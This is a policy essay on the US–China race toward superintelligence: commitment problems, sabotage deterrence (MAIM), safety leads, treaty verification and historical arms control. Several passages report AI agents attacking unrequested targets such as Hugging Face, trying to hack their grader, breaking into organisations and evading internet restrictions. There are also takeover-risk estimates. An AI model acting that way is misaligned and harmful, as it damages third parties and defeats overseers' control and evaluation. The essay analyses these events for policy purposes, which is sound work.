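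It may be hard to tell in advance which systems are tools. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. The agents had a specific job, a cybersecurity test. Tegmark could say that the attack shows they weren't tools, but OpenAI learned that only afterward.

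### Why the loser might strike first

War destroys things that both sides want, so rivals should usually prefer a bargain. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained how they can still fight when one is about to become much stronger. The rising state may promise to treat the other well, but nothing will force it to keep its word once it is dominant. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

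Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference could fail to prevent a Chinese attack if Chinese leaders doubt that America would keep it. Suppose they value their present independence at 1 and complete subjection at 0. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence and promises them terms they value at 0.8. A limited attack on American data centres would leave them with 0.4 on average, after allowing for the risk of a wider war. Both countries would prefer the promised terms to an attack. But if the Chinese leaders see only a 30% chance that America would keep its promise, and expect subjection otherwise, waiting is worth 0.24 to them and they should attack. They would need to be at least 50% confident in the promise to wait.

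The leading country might also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to a rival. A country with a six-month lead might use that lead to attack its rival's project.

Governments have faced a similar decision about nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev about acting together against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the idea. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel are widely believed to have wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm around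 2010.

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when their nuclear programs were attacked. China had none either when the United States considered attacking its program in 1964, and the United States still held back. That restraint is mildly reassuring about the risk of an attack between two nuclear powers. But a Chinese bomb could at most deter the United States, while superintelligence might let its owner disarm everyone else, so a country that was behind would have more to fear than the United States did in 1964.

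### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to stop the race. Its plan is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under the plan, if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this, no state would try. Two months earlier, Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War".

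*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it.

Several critics doubt that rivals could observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, the plan's red lines are unclear and nobody could monitor them. Data centres are harder to identify as threats than missile silos because the same data centre can run a chatbot one day and train a more powerful model the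 next.

A state may also not know who attacked it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists this among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons, along with doubts about whether sabotage would work and whether governments consider AI dangerous enough to justify military action. When Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to the company's technical report. If the victim had been a Chinese lab during a crisis, Beijing could have spent that week believing Washington was behind the attack.

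Sabotage would also become harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips could eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which are easy targets. In the meantime, companies might use AI to protect themselves against hackers, leaving missiles as the only effective threat. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model might then bomb a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because it could provide more time if a disaster or a decisive advantage seemed close.

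AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by replying that building superintelligence gives states a reason to attack each other whether or not anyone adopts the plan. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports this argument. In its simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes relations even less stable. The result follows from the model's assumed payoffs, so it shows that mutual sabotage is possible, but not how likely it is.

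If the defenders are right, the critics' objections are also objections to racing. Chinese leaders might attack too early if they couldn't tell how close an American project was to success, and any American policy that aimed at dominance would create that problem for them and for other countries. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete in AI itself. An American race with China could therefore provoke a Russian attack.

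Some researchers would rather make losing the race less frightening. A government that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has much less reason to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, and recommends restraint, mutual assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on the measures that steadied the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

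### The lead as a safety buffer

The best reply to the claim that racing endangers both sides is that a lead makes the leader safer. A country that is a year ahead can spend nine months testing a dangerous model and still finish first. If the Americans fall behind, Chinese developers whom they can't regulate will set the pace. On this view, anyone who worries about AI safety should want a larger American lead.

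The reply is right about a lead that already exists, and is consistent with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead allows more safety. It also supports guarding models against theft and restricting chip sales, which lengthen the lead without hurrying American developers. The reply is much weaker as an argument for hurrying. A developer that skips safety tests for a year to get six months further ahead takes the risk first, and the extra six months may not be enough to make up for it.

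In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how far extra time for safety work would lower the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at roughly 45% if the leading company mostly ignored the danger and left it to a small group of concerned employees. The risk fell to about 20% if the company had a lead of two to nine months and was willing to spend most of it on safety, to about 13% if the American government helped to secure one to three years for safety work, and to about 7% with a strong international agreement and a decade to spend.

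These are one researcher's judgements, and other experts would give very different figures. In these estimates, being willing to use a short lead to slow down lowers the risk by about 25 percentage points, while stretching that lead to between one and three years lowers it by only about 7 more. If that is right, someone who wants America to lead for the sake of safety should care most about whether the leader would slow down.

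A long lead also brings back the danger of attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would leave a known American project alone only if it thought it could still win, which is when the American lead provides the least buffer. So far, the United States has led by several months without provoking an attack. One likely reason is that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, so they don't see a lead of that size as a threat to China's survival. American officials who say that whoever wins AI wins everything give those advisers a reason to reconsider.

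### What the leaders did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

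This makes the safety-buffer argument company policy. It makes some sense, since a careful company may make nobody safer by stopping while a careless one continues. But several closely matched companies can all say that they have no significant lead, and then none of them has to pause. Anthropic's nearest competitor is usually OpenAI or Google, so an American lead of several months over China doesn't give any one American company several months to pause.

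The companies did pause after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

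On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then paused nearly all training and use of its most capable models with software tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release its next model in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

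No Chinese developer took the lead during these pauses. Most estimates given in months put the American lead at four to nine months, and two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead. So Bessent's objection that China won't pause isn't a good reason to reject pauses of a few weeks. The companies also acted without any promise from their rivals, which the model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't predict. But they stopped because their systems had already attacked somebody or escaped restrictions. A safety buffer is supposed to give a developer time for tests that would find such problems beforehand, and neither company had used enough of its lead for that testing.

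Amodei's essay of 12 September called for a more deliberate approach. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He considers earlier calls for a pause premature, because studying the models of 2023 to learn how to align today's would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

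Amodei's first step is to bring outside evaluators into the companies, which Anthropic has since begun to do. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This is the right remedy for the weakness in Anthropic's February policy, but companies can't easily do it alone, and he notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

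Amodei says his plan would preserve the American lead, but its delay of a year or two is longer than most estimates of that lead. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, each month of American delay would use up a month of lead, whether the Americans stopped or just slowed down. A nine-month lead would be gone before the delay reached a year. The plan could work if export controls widened the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or if China slowed down too. The lead might also shrink less than expected if Chinese labs depend on copying American models as heavily as US agencies allege.

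### Better red than dead

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, who supervised much of the research, later said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, a remark that Katzke and Futerman quote. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Greenblatt's most optimistic estimate for AI, 7%, is more than 20,000 times as high. Compton could insist on such a low figure because the physicists could calculate that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

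By the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and philosophers argued openly about whether defeat would be worse than destruction. Those who thought destruction would be worse said "better red than dead", and their opponents reversed the slogan.

Soon after the Second World War, Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. By 1958 he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament. In an exchange in *The New Leader*, an American magazine, he argued that if the Soviets refused every reasonable agreement, giving in to them would still be better than a war that might exterminate humanity, because Communist rule could later improve or end.

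His critics called this inconsistent, but he need not have changed his mind about communism. A war in 1948 would have been terrible but very unlikely to kill everyone, while a war ten years later might have done so. Someone with a fixed value of *v* should become less willing to confront a rival as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

Sidney Hook, a former Marxist who had become a fierce anti-communist, replied to Russell in the same magazine. He rejected the idea that survival is worth having whatever the terms. He also argued that Russell's position made defeat more likely, because a government that announces it would rather surrender than fight invites its enemy to demand surrender. Hook thought that if the West was visibly willing to fight, it would probably not have to do either.

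Hook's second argument is stronger, and it explains why politicians may sound as if they set *v* at zero when they don't. But it works much less well for AI, because being willing to die can deter an invader but doesn't make an untested AI system safer. And if Chinese leaders believe that Americans would rather risk extinction than lose, they have more reason to fear an American victory and to cut corners or attack to prevent it.

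In a 1958 book translated as *The Future of Mankind*, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave the dilemma more serious treatment than either slogan. He wrote that nuclear war could end human life and that totalitarian rule could end any life worth living. He refused to assume that survival must always come first, though he hoped people would change enough that they would not have to choose.

Jaspers had experienced total rule himself, living in Heidelberg under the Nazis with his Jewish wife. They planned to kill themselves if the police came for her, but American troops arrived shortly before the couple were due to be deported. His experience shows how bad total rule can be, but also that people can outlive it if someone outside can end it. The countries of Eastern Europe, which Russell's critics might have written off in 1958, were free of Soviet control by 1991. These examples support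 a high *v* only if an AI-enabled autocracy could also end, which Amodei doubts.

In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for such choices. It applies when a country must risk one of two disasters and can't reliably estimate how likely either is, but knows which policy makes a disaster more likely. Kavka argued that the country should choose the policy with the smaller overall chance of disaster, even if that policy carries more risk of the worse one. He thought this could justify nuclear deterrence if Soviet domination was more likely under disarmament than war was under deterrence.

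In the first illustrative table for AI, racing brings a 15% chance of a rival's victory and a 25% chance of catastrophe, or 40% in all. Restraint brings 55% and 10%, or 65% in all, so Kavka's rule favours racing. In the second table, 40 of those 55 points are rough parity between the two countries. Restraint then carries only a 25% chance of disaster, and the rule favours restraint. Kavka also limited the rule to disasters that don't differ enormously in size. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than Chinese rule, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing, therefore can't use the rule to justify racing, even with the first table's figures.

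## Whether the rivals could agree instead

Under Kavka's rule, the recommendation reversed once rough parity was added to the list of outcomes. In that table, parity arose because neither country happened to pull ahead. Governments could also bring it about deliberately by agreeing not to race. An adviser who compares only "they win" with "we win" never considers such an agreement, and many opponents of racing think this omission is the biggest flaw in the argument.

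### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side gets 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. Each government would therefore break an agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence has a different structure, which they call a trust dilemma and which is better known as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. The hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare, and the others then go hungry. The table gives one side's payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example.

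| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Own side races** | 2 | 1 |

Each side now wants to do whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, a side gets 10 from holding back too and only 2 from racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable once both sides expect them.

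Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to it, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, so a little trust is enough. But this result depends on payoffs that favor restraint. If mutual restraint brought 4, racing alone 3, a two-sided race 2 and holding back alone 0, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a government would have to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back for restraint to be the better choice. Two governments that would both rather not race could end up racing because each was only 60% sure that the other would hold back.

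Which game a government is playing depends on whether it would rather win alone or have nobody race. Suppose an agreement that holds leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe and otherwise brings rough parity, which is worth 0.9 on a scale where an American victory is 1. The agreement then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table compares this score with that of racing against a rival that holds back.

| What the government believes about racing alone | Score | Game |
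|---|---|---|
| 15% chance of catastrophe, otherwise a victory worth 1 | 0.85 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25% chance of catastrophe, otherwise a victory worth 1 | 0.75 | Stag hunt |
| 15% chance of catastrophe, otherwise a temporary lead worth 0.9 | 0.765 | Stag hunt |
| 15% chance of catastrophe, otherwise a victory worth 0.8 because someone at home may seize power | 0.68 | Stag hunt |

The last three rows assume that the government would still race if its rival did. A government that thought a two-sided race would almost certainly end in disaster would hold back whatever its rival did.

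Katzke and Futerman think racing while the other side holds back is dangerous enough that both governments should prefer mutual restraint. Their argument needs only a mild preference, but both governments have to hold it, and each has to believe that the other does. If Washington would rather win alone, it will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race too.

President Trump has given Chinese officials reason to think he would rather win alone. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most published estimates.

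Rivals can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Two petrol stations on the same road may keep their prices high for years, because each knows the other would match a cut the next morning. This works only if each rival can see what the other is doing and neither can win outright with a single betrayal. If the first country to build a superintelligence could dominate the other permanently, the loser would never get a chance to retaliate. An agreement would then depend on whether inspectors could discover cheating before the cheating country finished building one.

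### How often an agreement would have to hold

The adviser who values a Chinese victory at 0.2 scored racing at 0.63 and unilateral restraint at 0.46. Suppose she values an agreement that holds at 0.81, and thinks one that fails would leave the United States no better off than unilateral restraint. If *h* is the chance that the agreement holds, it beats racing when:

0.81*h* + 0.46(1 − *h*) > 0.63

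So *h* must be above 0.17 / 0.35, or about 49%. Even someone who dreads Chinese rule should prefer an agreement to a race if the agreement is about as likely to hold as to fail. The next table shows how this threshold changes when she varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Racing | Agreement holds | Agreement fails | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 49% |
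| Inspectors catch cheating early | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 22% |
| Rival gets far ahead in secret | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Parity is worth 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 65% |
| China speeds up in response to an American race | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 23% |

Good inspection makes a broken agreement less damaging, because the United States can resume work with most of its lead. It also makes cheating less tempting, so the agreement is more likely to hold.

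The adviser who sets *v* at 0.7 doesn't need a calculation, because he already scores unilateral restraint above racing. He would choose even an agreement that was sure to fail over a race.

These figures are for an agreement that one side breaks after both have signed it. Talks that collapse before anyone signs do much less harm, because American companies can keep working while the diplomats meet. An adviser who gives the talks a 10% chance of producing a treaty can therefore still recommend holding them. Until it is time to sign, she does not need to be confident that the treaty would hold.

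### What an agreement would have to limit

Inspectors can't count superintelligences the way they count missiles, so an agreement would have to limit the things that developers need to build one.

Advanced chips are the easiest to track because only a handful of factories make them. Governments could register each new chip when it left the factory and record who owned it. Tracing the millions already sold, including those smuggled into China, would be harder. Beijing would also have to open Huawei's production to inspection.

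The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. But a photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are doing, so inspectors would need another way to check that.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would cap the computation in a single training run at 10²⁴ operations. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses.

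Some rough arithmetic shows why the limits are so low. An H100 performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would reach the cap in about a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest models of 2025, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would take the same 1,000 chips about 40 years. A secret project with 1,000 chips would therefore be no threat to the leading companies today.

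It could become one as algorithms improve. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the 40 years would shrink to about seven months. The agreement would have to steadily lower its cap on computation or restrict research into better algorithms, which a few people can do in an ordinary office.

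A cluster of 1,000 chips uses only about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, so inspectors would be unlikely to find it from its power use alone. They would have to rely on missing chips, intercepted messages and employees willing to report their own government.

### Inspection and secrecy

Governments have another reason to resist inspection, even when they intend to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning enough to threaten the country they are inspecting. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspectors can do this most easily when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't widely used across the economy and armed forces.

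General-purpose AI fails both conditions, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all military AI is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would stand out from civilian work and nobody would depend on the result yet. A government could protect its other secrets by keeping its everyday military AI in separate data centres.

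They are probably right that nobody would depend on it, but it is less clear that it would stand out. A crash programme in the desert would look different from civilian work. But the leading companies develop each new model by improving on the last, and they sell most of them, so an inspector might see nothing unusual about the training run that went too far.

### The state of verification research

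In July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. They concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. But many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has thoroughly tested whether a determined government could fool them.

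Some methods need less new equipment. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then rerun a few short, randomly chosen stretches to check whether the declared data and code produced the declared model. This would expose a developer who lied about a training run, but it couldn't reveal an undeclared run.

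Chip tracking is closer to practical use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from how long it took to communicate with the company's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia that July to explain suspected "backdoors" in one of its chips. Beijing is unlikely to accept a monitoring device from an American company unless Chinese engineers can take it apart, and Washington would feel the same about one from Huawei.

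Amodei thinks outside evaluators working inside the companies are the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them with the supervisors regulators place in banks. Such evaluators would be harder to use between rival countries. The US government would not want Chinese evaluators at Anthropic, where they might copy its models, and Beijing would have the same worry about Americans at DeepSeek. Each country could use its own evaluators and share some of the results, but the other would have to trust those results.

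Advocates of winning need verification too. If the United States built superintelligence first and wanted to stay ahead permanently, it would have to know that China had stopped trying to build its own. Unless it planned to occupy China, it would need chip registers and inspectors much like those in a treaty between equals.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the United Nations with the American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. It would have its own inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

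Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Americans would not disarm before they had inspectors in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets would not admit inspectors while only America had the bomb. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

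The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Stalin had a bomb programme by then and probably would have rejected any plan that let foreigners into Soviet laboratories. The American terms still made it easy for him to refuse. He would have had to stop his programme and reveal the country's uranium deposits while the United States kept its weapons and the knowledge to make more. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has the same weakness.

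### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

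Negotiators later spent years drafting inspection rules for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, and AI companies would have similar objections.

Inspection worked much better for missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in less than four years. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The inspectors could examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile without learning how the missiles worked. These inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and it left the treaty in 2019.

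Inspectors can miss work that a country doesn't declare, as they did in Iraq. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at a site the agency had been visiting. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work.

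For AI, the Soviet biological programme is the more worrying precedent. Soviet scientists could do forbidden work in buildings that looked like ordinary laboratories, and AI developers could similarly use ordinary data centres. But large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of power, which makes them easier to find than anthrax production. An agreement that limited the biggest projects would have a reasonable chance of working, but one that depended on finding every small project would probably fail.

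How long a country would have to cheat may be a bigger difference. The Soviet Union cheated on the convention for nearly two decades without gaining the power to dominate anyone. If AI research became explosive, a country might need to cheat for only a few months to gain that power.

### Negotiating from strength

Anthropic and Amodei want the United States to negotiate from a larger lead, because they expect Beijing to offer more when it has less hope of winning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. But Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

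The 1987 missile treaty is their best precedent. In 1979 NATO announced that it would station new American missiles in Europe unless the Soviet Union gave up similar ones. The Soviets refused and walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983. They returned in 1985, and the two sides eventually agreed to scrap the whole class. But Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered as much as the missiles, and NATO was matching a Soviet weapon instead of seeking dominance.

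Other cases suggest that negotiations work better between equals. The American atomic monopoly didn't produce a deal in 1946. In 1967 the United States was still well ahead in long-range missiles when President Johnson asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. The two countries agreed on the first limits in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

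The earlier figures help explain why. Suppose a race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, and each government assigns a value of 0.2 to the other's victory and 0.81 to an agreement that holds.

| Chance that America or China wins | Value of racing to America | Value of racing to China | America's gain from agreeing | China's gain from agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% each | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
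| 60% and 15% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 75% and 0% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Anthropic is right that as the American lead grows, China gains more from an agreement and should accept worse terms. But America gains less, so its leaders have less reason to offer one. Trump's remark about not opening up while ahead fits the last row. Racing also becomes nearly worthless to China, which gives its leaders more reason to consider an attack.

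Early talks also have problems. Chinese advisers who don't expect AGI soon may see little reason to admit foreign inspectors to prevent it. They might also suspect Washington of wanting a treaty in order to hold back the Chinese economy. US officials would give up some of the American lead before anyone had shown that the monitoring devices worked.

The two approaches need not conflict yet. Neither country would lose any of its lead by testing those devices together, and a president who hoped to negotiate from strength in 2028 would need them to be ready by then.

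### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In July 2026, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" drew attention to the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development. Amodei linked to it that September in an essay making his own case for slowing down, but neither document could commit a government to doing so.

The two governments began with more limited talks, meeting in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 they held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a statement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

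The incident channel could be useful even without limits on development. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese company as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, a direct line would let Washington tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered the attack, though Chinese officials would still have to believe the denial. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line.

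Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on AI chips and on the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, a step Anthropic had wanted. China threatened countermeasures, but its account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The new restrictions did not end the talks, but there is no sign that they produced concessions.

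Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that this would not affect the competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding goes further than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

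It is also weaker in form. Neither government included it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Having an officer approve an AI system's recommendations every few seconds might count as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machines unless the two countries specify which decisions people must make.

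Trump's position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include an international inspectorate.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Bessent said beforehand that officials planned to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. If American and Chinese experts came to trust the same tests, they would have one of the tools a treaty needs, but neither government has proposed limits that those tests could help enforce.

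## Whether any side should win

Rough parity between the United States and China has so far been valued at 0.8 or 0.9, a little less than an American victory. A pluralist would value it at more than 1. Pluralism here means the view that no single state or bloc should gain lasting dominance through the technology, even if the better side wins without an accident or a war. Critics such as Katzke and Futerman want an agreement mainly because racing is dangerous, so a safe race would meet most of their objections. A pluralist would still object to either side gaining lasting dominance.

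Suppose an adviser values parity at 1.05 and an American victory at 1. By her values, a policy that turns parity into victory makes things worse, even if it adds no risk. She can still support an American lead while the likely alternative is Chinese dominance, but she should stop once America might dominate too. This makes her an unreliable ally for either government.

### Power that answers to nobody

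Even if the winning country had no coup and kept holding elections, foreigners would have no vote in them, so its leaders would have little reason to care what foreigners thought. In the fifth century BC, Athens was a democracy and led a voluntary alliance of Greek cities against Persia. It gradually turned its allies' contributions into tribute, moved the common treasury to Athens and used force against cities that tried to leave. In 416 BC Athens, still a democracy, besieged the island of Melos, which had refused to join. When Melos surrendered, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

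In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. By that standard, other countries would be unfree under a dominant America even if no president ever gave them an order. People who care only about how well lives go may still think that an end to great-power war is worth some dependence.

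### Values that may be wrong

A dominant government could mean well and still make a permanent mistake. If Britain had locked in its values in 1750, it would have kept slavery and hanging for shoplifting. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection" to guard against this. Once humanity was safe from extinction, people would take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future was best before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, also warned against locking in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors nobody can see yet.

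One government could in principle rule the world and hold a long reflection, but a ruler with no equals may hear only from people who depend on him. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that most of the benefit of hearing disagreement would come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred.

The same essay models how many people should share power. In the model, a few powerholders are devoted to the right values, whatever those are, and about as many rivals want the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else is easily satisfied and doesn't care what happens in distant galaxies, so the first two groups divide the galaxies between them. The value of the future is the share that the first group gets.

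The table assumes that each of these two groups includes one person in 10,000. The last column adds "destroyers", who would ruin everything if even one of them held power. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and the table uses one in 100,000.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
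| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | Less than 0.01% |

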